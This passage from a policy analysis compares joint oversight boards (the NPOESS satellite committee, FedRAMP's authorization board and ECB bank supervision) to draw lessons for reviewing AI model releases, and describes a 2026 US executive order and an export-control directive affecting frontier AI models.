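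Before they could choose, the programme's rising cost triggered a review required by statute. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, when the expected cost of a major defence programme exceeds its baseline by 25% or more, the Secretary of Defense must certify to Congress that the programme is essential, that no cheaper alternative would do as well, that the new estimate is reasonable and that the management is adequate. NPOESS crossed the threshold in late November 2005 and could not continue without certification. Teams from all three agencies examined the four conditions, and in June 2006 the Defense Department, with its partners' agreement, certified the smaller and more expensive programme.

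Once the alternative was to lose the programme, the same agencies that had been commissioning further studies agreed on deep cuts in about seven months. This fits the theoretical point that the default matters as much as the members' preferences. The forced decision also had a drawback, because the agencies put existing weather forecasting first and dropped or weakened several climate instruments, some of which the committee later restored.

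Certification settled the outline of the new programme, but the agencies still had to approve a set of documents by 1 September 2006, including a revised acquisition strategy, an engineering plan and a new memorandum of agreement on who was responsible for what. By June 2007 the documents were about nine months late, which Powner attributed partly to the difficulty of getting them through three approval processes. GAO's *Environmental Satellites* (2008) reported that the memorandum and the baseline were still unsigned in spring 2008, and warned that the programme lacked the commitment it needed from its sponsors. The agencies approved the last document in December 2008, 27 months after the deadline.

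Two of these documents show how the Pentagon's arrangement caused delay, in a nearly pure example of the referral problem. The committee's members agreed on the details of the baseline, but the Under Secretary's office then overruled them, and the agencies spent several months renegotiating.

The memorandum of agreement took more than two years and went through many drafts at several levels of management. After the committee had agreed on a text, and the Secretary of Commerce and the head of NASA had signed it, the Under Secretary refused to approve it. The agencies needed more than another year to finish, as they argued over whether the Under Secretary should "consult with" or "coordinate with" the other members on NPOESS matters. In August 2008 the head of NOAA wrote to the Under Secretary, complaining that the Defense Department did not recognise the committee's role in managing the programme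 or its authority to make decisions.

The memorandum supports the referral explanation less than the baseline does, because the Under Secretary stated a position, which was a refusal to share power. Regular attendance would probably have brought out the objection sooner, before two other agencies had signed, but would not have removed it. The committee could not settle the dispute because the dispute was over the committee's own authority.

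Other questions did not reach the committee for a decision, and a board can't decide a question that its own staff keep from it, whatever mandates its members hold. The agencies disagreed about how secure the system needed to be, and their staffs discussed and studied the matter for two years before anyone notified the committee. As of June 2009, nobody had asked it for a decision. The Defense Department told GAO that two senior NOAA officials were reviewing and limiting what the programme's executive officer passed to the committee, in breach of the agencies' agreements. NOAA and the executive officer strongly disagreed, and NASA thought NOAA's extra oversight was a healthy check.

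The most important open question in 2009 was what to do about the whole programme. Its cost and schedule were no longer achievable, and a single failed launch could leave a gap of three to five years in satellite coverage. The committee had not approved a realistic estimate, decided whether to reduce the risk of a gap or accept it, or set a date for deciding. While the committee was undecided, the programme office paid for urgent repairs by pushing other work into later years. Nobody had chosen this as a policy, and it raised the eventual cost.

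Delay also put more pressure on NOAA than on the Pentagon. NOAA had launched the last satellite of its old series in February 2009 and expected it to last five years, while the Air Force still had three older satellites to launch. The Pentagon could therefore wait longer than NOAA for the committee to decide, and had less reason to make concessions to end the delay.

### What the committee did decide

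The committee had improved since 2005. It met every quarter, held extra teleconferences when necessary, and placed a government manager at the factory of the company building the main imaging sensor. It also made some substantive decisions despite the absence of the Pentagon's acquisition executive. In January 2008 it approved a replacement climate sensor for the demonstration satellite, and that May it approved a solar sensor for the first NPOESS satellite. In March 2009, after a briefing from outside reviewers, it decided to use the demonstration satellite's data for actual forecasting.

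GAO then examined how the committee handled the 22 significant risks that reached it in 2008. Eighteen concerned cost, schedule or technical trouble with two sensors, and the other 4 concerned the unsigned documents. The committee took some action on 17 of the 22 risks and chose to monitor the other 5. GAO found that the committee generally acted immediately, but that most of its actions either did not resolve the underlying problem or did so inefficiently. For example, the agencies completed the documents by the end of the year, but only after the long dispute described above.

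This complicates the claim that a board without authority defers decisions. On most of the risks that reached it, the committee issued instructions that didn't work, rather than postponing action. Some could count as deferral in a looser sense, because they asked for plans or studies while the main question remained open. But others, such as sending a manager to the factory, were real decisions about a sensor that kept failing its tests.

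The committee was also poor at following up on the tasks it assigned. GAO identified 18 that it had assigned between March 2007 and December 2008. The minutes of the first four meetings in that period explicitly listed 12 of them. The minutes of the next three listed none, so the auditors had to infer five from the text, and at least one more did not appear in the minutes at all. Only 7 of the 18 tasks had clearly been completed. In May 2008, for instance, the committee asked two groups of cost analysts to reconcile their estimates, and the later minutes do not make clear whether they did. The programme later said that 12 tasks were complete and 6 were in progress.

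The programme's executive officer replied that most tasks were requests for information, and that people presented the information at later meetings without formally closing the tasks. That is plausible, so the count probably overstates how much work was left undone. The larger problem is that, without a named person, a date and a desired result for each task, members could not tell whether they had settled something or only discussed it.

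This fault was easy to fix. The Defense Department agreed to a tracking system, and the programme adopted one in July 2009, according to GAO's follow-up on its recommendations. The change took about a month and gave nobody new authority. A release board could adopt the same practice from its first meeting.

### Two different remedies

GAO's main recommendation was that the Secretary of Defense direct the Under Secretary to attend and take part in the committee's meetings. The department partly agreed, and replied that the Under Secretary would evaluate whether attendance was necessary. Its officials denied that the Under Secretary's absence was the root cause of the committee's problems, but conceded that attending could speed up information sharing and decisions.

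The committee had meanwhile commissioned its own review. Tom Young, a former president of the aerospace company Martin Marietta, led the NPOESS Independent Review Team, a group of experienced space programme managers that included generals and former NASA directors. The team began interviewing officials and contractors in October 2008 and delivered its final report in June 2009. It thought the programme had an "extraordinarily low" probability of success as it stood.

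The panel agreed with the auditors about representation. The Pentagon's member lacked the proper authority, so each decision required another meeting and more coordination before it was final. The panel advised that members should either be the decision-makers or have the appropriate authority from them. It also criticised the committee for going too deeply into the details of the programme and leaving many of the most important questions unresolved. More authority alone would not correct the second problem, and could make it worse if members used it to settle more details.

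The panel concluded that the agencies wanted different satellites. The Defense Department was content with the existing ones and would not pay for anything better. NOAA was already using data from NASA's more advanced research satellites, which were well past their design life, so the old standard would have been worse than what it already had. NASA wanted better climate data. The panel thought only the White House, not the committee, could resolve this difference.

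It considered each way out and expected one of the agencies to block it. A programme that met all the existing requirements on a realistic budget would need more money than the Defense Department was willing to provide. NOAA and NASA would probably reject a programme that fitted the available money. The members were caught in Scharpf's joint-decision trap, and giving each of them a full mandate would only have let them discover this sooner.

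The panel recommended ending shared control of NPOESS. It said the White House should define the programme's purpose, and one organisation should then run it with full responsibility for staff, budget and contracts. The panel preferred NOAA for this role, with NASA buying the satellites on NOAA's behalf, because NOAA had the broadest responsibility for weather and climate and was the programme's natural advocate. The Executive Committee would continue as an advisory forum where agencies could discuss strategy and the Defense Department could make its future needs known.

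The panel accepted putting members with authority on the existing committee as a repair, but for the future it advised taking the decisions away from the committee. This is almost the opposite of the usual lesson from NPOESS, which is that a joint board needs members with authority.

### Separating the causes of delay

The auditors' evidence makes it possible to assign many of the delays to a main cause, although the causes sometimes overlapped.

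| What was late | Length of delay | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Programme baseline after the 2006 restructuring | Several months of renegotiation | The Under Secretary's office overruled what the members had agreed |
| Memorandum of agreement | More than two years, including more than a year after two agencies had signed | A dispute over the committee's authority; the Under Secretary's absence made it worse |
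| Decision on the level of security | At least two years | The agencies disagreed, and nobody brought the question to the committee |
| Main imaging sensor, by spring 2008 | Eight months | Poor workmanship and slow testing |
| First NPOESS satellite, between 2006 and 2009 | Fourteen months | The programme moved money and work to repairing sensors |
| Decision on what the system should deliver | Unsettled until 2010 | Conflicting requirements and budgets |

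The launch delays were largely technical. The demonstration satellite slipped by eight months in 2008 and another seven in 2009 because the main imaging sensor was late, then by nine more in 2010 because of trouble with another key sensor, for a total of two years. The physical faults were fairly ordinary, and an Under Secretary's attendance at committee meetings would not have prevented them: overstressed semiconductors, a faulty calibration target and badly designed circuit cards. In one case a subcontractor damaged parts of a sensor because it had not followed the proper test procedure, according to the American Institute of Physics summary *GAO Report Examines National Polar-orbiting Operation Environmental Satellite System* (2010).

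The growth in cost after 2006 also had little direct connection with authority. The estimate rose from $12.5 billion in June 2006 to $13.95 billion in December 2008, and GAO expected it to rise by about another billion. Adding up the components that GAO listed gives $2.43 billion:

- About $1.56 billion, or 64%, came from operations and support. Officials had relied on outdated figures for these, and had left the last two years of the programme out of the estimate.
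- About $670 million, or 28%, came from development problems, mostly with sensors, and from stopping and restarting other work to pay for repairs.
- Up to $200 million, or 8%, would pay for new security requirements.

None of these items is a charge for late decisions. Slow decisions might have indirectly added to the costs in the second and third groups, but the auditors did not estimate by how much. The larger increase before 2006 is harder to break down. In late 2005 GAO blamed management at several levels, from the subcontractor to the executive leadership, and part of the later increase came from planning to run the programme until 2026 instead of 2020.

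However, the technical trouble was partly linked to the committee's weakness. The outside reviewers told GAO that sensor problems were harder to resolve because any agency could reopen a decision. The government's manager at the factory said that customers' differing expectations and priorities made progress difficult. The budget also made the work harder. The NPOESS Independent Review Team reported that contractors would lay off members of the spacecraft team to save money in the short term, and that the programme had spread out its purchases of sensor parts and lost the bulk discount. A committee able to agree on a realistic budget might have avoided some of these costs.

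There is therefore good evidence that missing authority caused a few specific delays in approving documents and made others worse. Missing authority does not explain most of the lost years or extra billions. Half of the referral explanation also remains untested in this case. If it is right, decisions should have become faster once the absent principal started to attend, but the White House broke up the programme eight months after the audit.

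### The split and its results

In August 2009 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led a task force to find a better way to manage NPOESS. In February 2010 the office's director announced that the agencies would no longer buy the satellites together. NOAA would be responsible for the satellites that cross the equator in the afternoon, and the Defense Department for those that cross it in the early morning. The agencies would continue to cooperate where cooperation had worked, for example in controlling the satellites. An official above all three agencies thus took about six months to settle a question that the committee had been unable to settle for years.

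The panel's preferred plan was for NOAA to run one programme for everybody, but the White House created two. Splitting the programme meant the agencies no longer had to agree on a common design, and it also removed most of the savings that had justified the merger in 1994.

NOAA expected its new programme, the Joint Polar Satellite System, to cost $11.9 billion, and the Defense Department's first estimate for its own programme started at $5 billion, according to AIP. The total was nearly $17 billion, compared with just under $15 billion for NPOESS, although the Pentagon's plans were incomplete and the totals are not strictly comparable. The first NOAA satellite was due to launch in 2015, a year later than the NPOESS satellite it replaced. GAO thought the split would probably delay the first launch further, raise the overall cost and remove some capabilities. Representative Brad Miller, who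 chaired the House subcommittee, warned that it might produce two programmes with the same problems.

Separation also created a new risk. The agencies no longer had a joint committee where one could object to another's decisions, and GAO warned that each might stop supporting the other's requirements. This soon looked realistic, when NOAA removed sensors that NPOESS would have carried in the afternoon orbit and it was unclear how that would affect other agencies. David Powner of GAO told Congress that, without a common strategy, agencies would continue to buy whatever they most needed at the time and the country could lose important long-term measurements.

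NOAA's new programme is a useful test because NOAA clearly had the final decision authority, although NASA still bought the satellites. Even so, in June 2012 NOAA had not finalised the programme's cost, schedule or capabilities, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites*. The agencies planned to have a baseline by the end of that November, more than two and a half years after the split. Some of this time went into moving staff and contracts from the old programme, so poor decision-making should not be blamed for the whole delay.

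But in September 2012 another panel under Tom Young called the oversight of NOAA's satellite programmes dysfunctional and criticised the agency's decision-making, Spaceflight Now reported. It also described the arrangement between NOAA and NASA as inefficient and confusing, although Young's earlier panel had recommended that division of work. Clear authority may have been necessary to get the programme moving again, but it did not make NOAA decide quickly or well. A government that replaced a joint release board with a lead agency could easily have the same problem.

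### Why Congress sent the auditors

Audits are good at tracing how a particular decision went wrong. GAO could establish that the members agreed on the baseline, that an office outside the committee overruled them and that the agencies then had to negotiate again. It could also compare the minutes with the risk lists to see which problems reached the committee late. Theory and laboratory experiments cannot supply this kind of detail about a real board.

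We can't tell from these audits how common such failures are, because GAO did not pick the committee at random. By June 2009 the House Committee on Science and Technology and its subcommittees had held six hearings on NPOESS in six years. According to the briefing paper for the last hearing, in the House committee's published record, Congress asked GAO to concentrate on the Executive Committee because of its "repeated inability to make even basic decisions". Congress would have had no reason to ask about a joint committee that approved its documents on time, so the audit would have looked much the same whether half of all joint boards fail in this way or only one in fifty.

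## Boards with approval power in cloud computing and banking

Two joint boards that routinely grant approvals are useful to compare with NPOESS. Until 2024, one cleared cloud services (computing that companies rent out over the internet) for use by the US government. The other supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Members of both had the power to decide, so if a lack of authority is the main cause of deferral, both boards should have decided promptly.

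### Three information chiefs

Every federal agency has to be satisfied that a cloud service is secure before using it. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that agencies could share this work. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs FedRAMP. Until 2024 the programme's main decision-making body was the Joint Authorization Board, whose three members were the chief information officers of GSA, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

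Under FedRAMP's *Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program Joint Authorization Board Charter* (2012), each of the board's three members had a vote, which a deputy could cast instead. The members' technical staff assessed the files and recommended a decision. Approving a service required a unanimous vote, but a majority could change the security requirements, set the order of the queue or review an existing approval. The board had no deadline but was required to review files "in a timely manner as resources allow".

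The board granted a provisional authorisation, which the charter defines as an initial statement of risk pending a final authorisation by the agency that buys the service. *FedRAMP Updates* (Conrad, 2023), a set of slides by the programme's then acting director, states that the approval is "not a risk acceptance". Each agency still had to review the file and issue its own authority to operate. Federal information security law requires every agency to make its own decision about risk, according to ITIF's *Reforming FedRAMP*, a think-tank report from 2020. Separate decisions also make practical sense because the risk depends on how an agency uses the service. The same file-sharing service is a minor risk in an office that uses it for canteen menus and a serious one in a hospital that uses it for patient records.

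An early design document, *Potential Assessment and Authorization Approach*, gave the agency sponsoring each service a rotating seat on the board. The charter left that seat out, so no voting member would bear the risk of using a service unless one of the three departments was the customer.

GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes how a company that the board did not select could instead ask a single agency to review its service, and FedRAMP's programme office would then check the result. The board's authority was therefore limited. It could complete a security review on behalf of the whole government, but it couldn't make any agency use a service or bar a service from all agencies.

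### Slow despite having authority

The board's approval process was supposed to take about six months, but four years after FedRAMP began, it was taking 12 to 24 months. To find out why, FedRAMP's staff traced every meeting, phone call and submission from a company's first inquiry onwards, and published the results in an unusually frank case study (FedRAMP, 2017).

Reviewers often spent six months or more on documents alone. A security plan and its attachments could exceed 1,000 pages and covered about 300 requirements. Companies reworded the text until it matched a requirement, even when it no longer matched the system. The programme office and the board's reviewers separately asked similar questions. The review also assessed a system's security at a single moment, although companies kept changing their services. The staff noted that the process had no clear decision points and that nobody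 made decisions at the start.

Almost all the delay came before the three officials had anything to vote on. FedRAMP had also never treated speed as a goal, because security was the main reason agencies gave for avoiding the cloud. None of these problems is a lack of authority. The case study does not attribute the delay to the unanimity rule or describe members going back to their departments for instructions.

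The redesigned process required a company to pass a readiness check and complete its full security test before the board opened the file. The schedule then allowed one week for detailed meetings with the board, three or four weeks for the board to review the documents, about three weeks for corrections, and four weeks for the board to approve the corrected version. Three companies of different sizes tried the new process and received decisions after 13, 16 and 20 weeks. Later cases took 12 to 19 weeks.

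Some of this improvement came from measuring from a later starting point, because testing used to happen in the middle of the review. But the preparatory steps take only two to four months, and adding four months to the slowest trial gives about 37 weeks, still well below the old minimum of a year. The reform changed the procedure but not the members' authority, since the same three offices held the votes before and after. The figures are FedRAMP's own and there were only three trial cases, but the results are hard to explain if authority is what determines speed.

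Even with shorter reviews, the board could handle only a few companies. ITIF reported that by 2020 the board typically reviewed three a quarter because it lacked the resources for more. In April 2023, 300 services had authorisations by one route or the other, and another 92 were in progress. At a dozen a year, the board would have needed almost eight years to clear those 92. One company told GAO that after it submitted its file, the board did not respond to requests for an update for several months. The company was one of 13 in a sample that GAO did not consider representative.

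The approvals saved work. By April 2023 the 24 largest agencies had used FedRAMP authorisations 1,478 times, or about five times per service. But nine agencies admitted using cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation, although OMB required it. Officials gave reasons such as special needs and services that predated the programme, and GAO faulted OMB for not monitoring compliance. A joint board's approval requirement is less effective if nobody checks that people follow it.

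### Why the government replaced the board

Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022 and created a new FedRAMP Board. In July 2024 OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* withdrew the 2011 memorandum that had given the old board its authority.

FedRAMP closed the Joint Authorization Board and its approval route in May 2024, two months before OMB issued the new policy. FedRAMP (2024) acknowledged that the board had paused work on the companies in its queue for reasons unrelated to those companies. In a letter that September, the House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that companies that had invested time and money were in limbo. According to FedRAMP (2025), the board was inactive for nearly a year. This was a clear case of deferral by a board whose members had full authority to approve the files.

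The new arrangement takes individual cases away from the joint board.

| Question | Joint Authorization Board | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the security requirements? | The board, by majority | The FedRAMP Board, which must be able to decide without unanimity |
| Who approves a service for the programme? | The board, unanimously; or one agency, with a check by the programme office | GSA, under the FedRAMP Board's rules, often after one agency has reviewed the service |
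| Who accepts the risk of using it? | Each agency | Each agency |

The FedRAMP Board has up to seven members, including at least one each from GSA, Defense and Homeland Security. It approves requirements and policies but takes no part in approving individual services, according to GovCon Wire's *OMB Establishes FedRAMP Board* (2024). Under FedRAMP's *M-24-15 Section VII. Roles and Responsibilities*, which reproduces part of OMB's policy, the members should seek consensus but must adopt procedures for reaching a final decision when they can't agree.

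FedRAMP's output then rose sharply from an average of fewer than 50 authorisations a year over the previous five years (FedRAMP, 2025). In the year to September 2025 it completed 131 by the traditional route and 13 through a pilot of a new one. Its director, Pete Waterman, said in Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026) that the average final review had fallen from a year to under 30 days, even though the programme had its smallest staff and budget in more than ten years. At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 of its 80 or more staff worked on assessments, and Waterman then assigned almost everyone to them.

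Reviews became faster partly because the new Board gave reviewers an easier task. Reviewers now made sure that agencies had enough information to judge the risk, and stopped trying to eliminate all risk themselves.

The annual total also makes the programme look slightly better than it was, because it includes much of a backlog of nearly 90 services. Only 77 new ones entered the traditional route that year. The 30 days cover only FedRAMP's final check, after an agency has finished its own review. In late 2024 a company without a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two or three years. The published figures don't measure how many services turned out to be insecure after approval, so they can't show whether the faster reviews were as good as the slower ones.

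In June 2026 FedRAMP opened its new route, 20x, to companies generally (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). This route relies heavily on automated checks and does not require an agency sponsor. The Board had already voted to support letting companies notify the government of significant changes instead of asking permission (MeriTalk, *FedRAMP Eyes June Release for 2026 Consolidated Rules*, 2026).

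These changes make agencies more responsible for monitoring a service after approval, which some were not fully doing. In 2026, GAO recommended that the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration fully implement continuous monitoring and incident response for their cloud services (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*).

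### Approval by silence at the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks, a little over a hundred of them, since November 2014. Each bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB staff and national supervisors, led by someone from the ECB. If the team thinks the bank should hold more capital, for example, it drafts a decision. The bank normally has two weeks to comment before the draft goes to the Supervisory Board.

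The Supervisory Board consists of a chair, a vice-chair, four ECB representatives and a member from the national supervisor of each participating country. It decides most matters by simple majority. The EU regulation that created the system in 2013 requires members to act in the interest of the Union as a whole and forbids them to seek or take instructions from governments or anyone else. These rules address two of the causes of delay that theory predicts. A member can't hold up a decision to get instructions from a minister, and one country can't block it alone. Members may still favour banks from their home countries, but they have to persuade a majority.

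The Supervisory Board does not formally have the last word. Under the EU treaties, the ECB's decision-making bodies are its Executive Board and its Governing Council, which brings together the six members of the Executive Board and the governors of the euro area's national central banks. The Governing Council's main business is monetary policy, and it would struggle to study every bank's file. The regulation therefore uses a non-objection procedure:

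1. The Supervisory Board adopts a complete draft decision and sends it to the Governing Council.
2. The Governing Council has a set period to object, of no more than ten working days, or 48 hours in an emergency.
3. If it objects, it must give its reasons in writing. It can't rewrite the draft.
4. If it does not object in time, the decision takes effect.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Governing Council keeps formal authority while the Supervisory Board has most of the real authority. A decision that passes through the Council's silence is less likely to have gone unreviewed here, because a specialist team has already prepared the draft and the Supervisory Board has voted on it.

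The system can act quickly. On 6 June 2017 the ECB declared that Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank that was running out of cash, was failing or likely to fail. By the next morning a separate EU authority had arranged its sale to Santander. But supervisors had long known about the bank's troubles, so the speed of the last step shows little about whether they should have acted earlier.

### Decisions the boards never see

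Even though silence counted as consent, the early system sent too many decisions to the Supervisory Board. The ECB must judge whether people appointed to run or oversee banks are fit for the job, and these assessments are among its most numerous decisions. In its first audit of the system, in 2016, the European Court of Auditors recommended streamlining the process and delegating some decisions to lower levels so that the Supervisory Board could concentrate on more demanding issues.

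Since 2017 senior ECB managers have been able to make certain decisions themselves. The Governing Council first specifies a type of decision and the criteria for delegating it, and the Executive Board then names the managers who may sign. The first types covered the fitness of bank directors and changes in whether a bank is large enough for direct ECB supervision. Later types included routine decisions about banks' capital and purchases of large stakes in banks.

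The managers' powers are limited. The delegation for directors, for instance, doesn't cover appointments at the top company of a banking group. Managers can approve ordinary requests, but refusals generally go through the full procedure, as do cases that are too complex or sensitive for a manager to settle. The managers act on behalf of the Governing Council, which remains responsible for their decisions.

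This resembles the earlier calculation, in which letting members settle four in five questions themselves removed most of the delay. The ECB goes further, because the board does not need to meet on ordinary questions at all.

Clear authority hasn't always led to firm decisions. The European Court of Auditors returned to the subject in 2023. Its report, *EU supervision of banks' credit risk*, found that the ECB had not used its powers efficiently to ensure that banks covered their credit risks. It did not set proportionately higher capital requirements for banks with higher risks, or escalate its measures enough when problems persisted. The ECB can thus decide on schedule without resolving the underlying problem, much as the NPOESS committee issued instructions on its sensor risks without resolving them.

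### What the two cases have in common

Both systems handle many decisions of the same few types, but they differ in most other ways that matter for a release board.

| | Joint Authorization Board | FedRAMP since 2024 | ECB bank supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | About a dozen companies a year around 2020 | 144 authorisations in the year to September 2025 | Roughly 2,000 decisions a year |
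| Repeatability | High: about 300 standard requirements | High, and increasingly automated | Mixed: from ordinary appointments to failing banks |
| Legal basis | Executive memorandum | Statute and executive policy | EU treaty and regulation |
| Who bears the risk | The agency that uses the service | The agency that uses the service | The bank's owners, creditors and depositors, and deposit insurers |
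| If the final decision-maker does nothing | The file waits | The file waits | The draft takes effect |

A board's legal basis seems to affect how long it lasts more than how fast it works. OMB could end the Joint Authorization Board's mandate by withdrawing a memorandum, whereas EU governments would have to agree unanimously to change the regulation behind the ECB's powers. A release board that rested on an executive order would be similarly easy to abolish, and developers waiting for its approval could end up in the same position as the cloud companies in 2024.

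The difference in who bears the risk is a bigger obstacle to copying FedRAMP. Its approvals can be provisional because an agency that distrusts a service can decline to use it. A hospital that declines to use a new AI model can still be attacked by someone who uses the model to find flaws in the hospital's software. A FedRAMP-style approval would therefore suit decisions about whether an organisation should adopt a model better than decisions about whether the public should have access to it. Bank supervision is closer to a decision about public access, since a bank's failure can hurt people who never dealt with it. The ECB's decision binds the bank without a second approval from each country.

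FedRAMP and the ECB both delegated decisions once they had written criteria for approval. FedRAMP has a catalogue of security requirements, and EU law lists what to check in a bank director, including reputation, experience, conflicts of interest and time for the job. But the ECB chose to delegate its easier cases, so its record doesn't show whether managers would judge harder cases worse than a board would.

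Still, delegation depended on agreed standards, which may not exist for a new AI model. If the model shows an ability that no earlier model had, a reviewer may have no agreed test for it and no agreed level at which it becomes too dangerous. The board would have to set the standard while deciding whether to approve the model, and full authority would not help its members choose that standard. FedRAMP took years to make its review predictable, even with a published list of requirements.

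Some release decisions are more repetitive, and a board could delegate these to staff. Staff could add customers to a partner programme whose conditions the board had already set, or approve a minor update that passed the same tests as the previous version. Proposed refusals and cases involving unfamiliar abilities would go to the full board, as difficult cases do at the ECB. Copying FedRAMP's move from requiring permission to requiring only notification would be riskier, because retraining can give a model new abilities its developer did not intend. Somebody would therefore have to test an update before deciding that it was minor.

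## Government review of AI releases in 2026

FedRAMP's reviewers and Europe's bank supervisors end their reviews by approving or rejecting the applicant. The process the US government set up in 2026 for reviewing AI models does not end in such a decision, at least formally. One official received delegated authority to decide which models qualify for review, while developers kept the authority to decide whether to release them. In the same month, however, the government used other means to stop one company's models and hold back another's.

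### What the June order delegates

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. The order gave three officials 60 days to design a voluntary review process. They were the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of Defense (acting through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through CISA, which helps protect civilian networks). The three had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST.

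The review applies to "covered frontier models", those whose advanced cyber capabilities pass a threshold based on classified tests. The review would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Question | Who decides under the order | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| How to test cyber capabilities and run the review | Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, after consulting others | 1 August 2026 |
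| Which models count as covered | The NSA director, after consulting others | None for individual models |
| Whether to submit a model | The developer | None |
| Which "trusted partners" get early access | The developer and the government together | None |
| Whether to release the model | The developer | None |

The NSA director has delegated authority in the strict sense, because the president handed over the decision in advance and the director only has to consult the other officials. The NSA is therefore the lead agency for classification rather than a member of a joint board. The order doesn't give the three officials who designed the process a chair, a voting rule or a way to settle disagreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the NSA as the lead on testing and the Treasury as the lead on a framework for disclosing models,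 but the order doesn't name a lead for either.

The director's authority is slightly unclear. The order assigns "such a determination" to the director right after a sentence about setting the threshold, so it could be read strictly to mean that the director sets the threshold and someone else applies it. A later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, without naming an office. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets the order to mean that the director decides which models are covered, which is the more natural reading.

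Classification has modest consequences. Under the order, the developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. This puts the review one step earlier than press reports often say. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), for example, describes the period as 30 days before public release. The 30 days are a maximum, and the order doesn't require the government to reach a conclusion by the end of them. By default, the developer can therefore release the model even if the reviewers can't agree.

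An earlier draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days for review, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss important risks if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the time was too short.

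The section on model review states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the order invokes no statute that could support mandatory licensing, and predicts that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it without one. But the order leaves intact the powers that agencies already hold under other laws. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that waited months to learn whether its model was covered would have no claim under the order.

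### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day a White House official told Semafor that the administration had completed it by 1 August, the order's deadline, and companies came to the White House to hear about it. But Forlini's sources described the document as the current draft, and she could not establish whether it was final.

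The order required the agencies to design the framework with AI developers. Anthropic wrote in June that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the order. But Semafor's sources said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details before the August meeting. Companies may have had more influence over the general approach than over the final text.

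The administration has not published the framework, so its contents are known only from people who attended or heard about the meetings. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

| Subject | Text of the June order | Press accounts of the August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed-source models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk |
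| Open-weight models | No mention | Excluded |
| Who examines the model | "The Federal Government" | Various officials, with no single office in charge |
| When to submit it | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | As close to launch-ready as possible, for a 30-day review |
| Protection during review | Safeguards for confidentiality, security and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |

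Axios' sources said the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". This looks like the vague compromise that Scharpf's theory predicts when several agencies must all agree. But the tests are classified, so the NSA may have an exact threshold that it hasn't shown the companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says this secrecy could also let the government widen or narrow its review without public notice.

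Excluding open-weight models is harder to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can undo their release. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes a similar point and predicts that the distinction will become harder to defend as open models catch up in cyber capability. The exclusion also covers Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. That may make little difference, because Chinese developers would have little reason to volunteer for an American security review. American developers of open models would have been more likely to take part.

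Officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Developers of open models disagree about whether they would be better off included. Nolan explains that exclusion would spare them a regulatory obstacle but could also lead their customers to switch to closed models that appear to have government approval.

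Asking for launch-ready models also has drawbacks. Reviewers who first see a model when it is nearly finished will find it hard to demand major changes, much like Aghion and Tirole's outside directors. The company will also have used the model internally by then. Nolan infers from Axios' report that the company's own staff would lose some access during the review. If so, the framework would pause some internal use, but the review would not cover the company's decision to begin it.

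The group of officials who examine each model is the closest thing in the US system to a joint oversight board. No published account explains how they reach a common view, or whether each can speak for an agency. Campus Technology reported eleven days after the deadline that the White House was still finalising what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations.

It is also unclear what the companies accepted. Nolan reports that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Other accounts describe only a briefing, and neither the government nor the companies have published a signed commitment. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework made public. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevented developers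 from sharing models with foreign governments.

### How the government stopped Fable 5

The government had already shown that it could use export controls to stop a model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a directive that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to the trade site Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The directive required Anthropic to get an individual licence before sharing either model with any foreign national. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the directive also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

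The government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security considered the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. That law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has often used this power to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Heal Security identified a provision of the same law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

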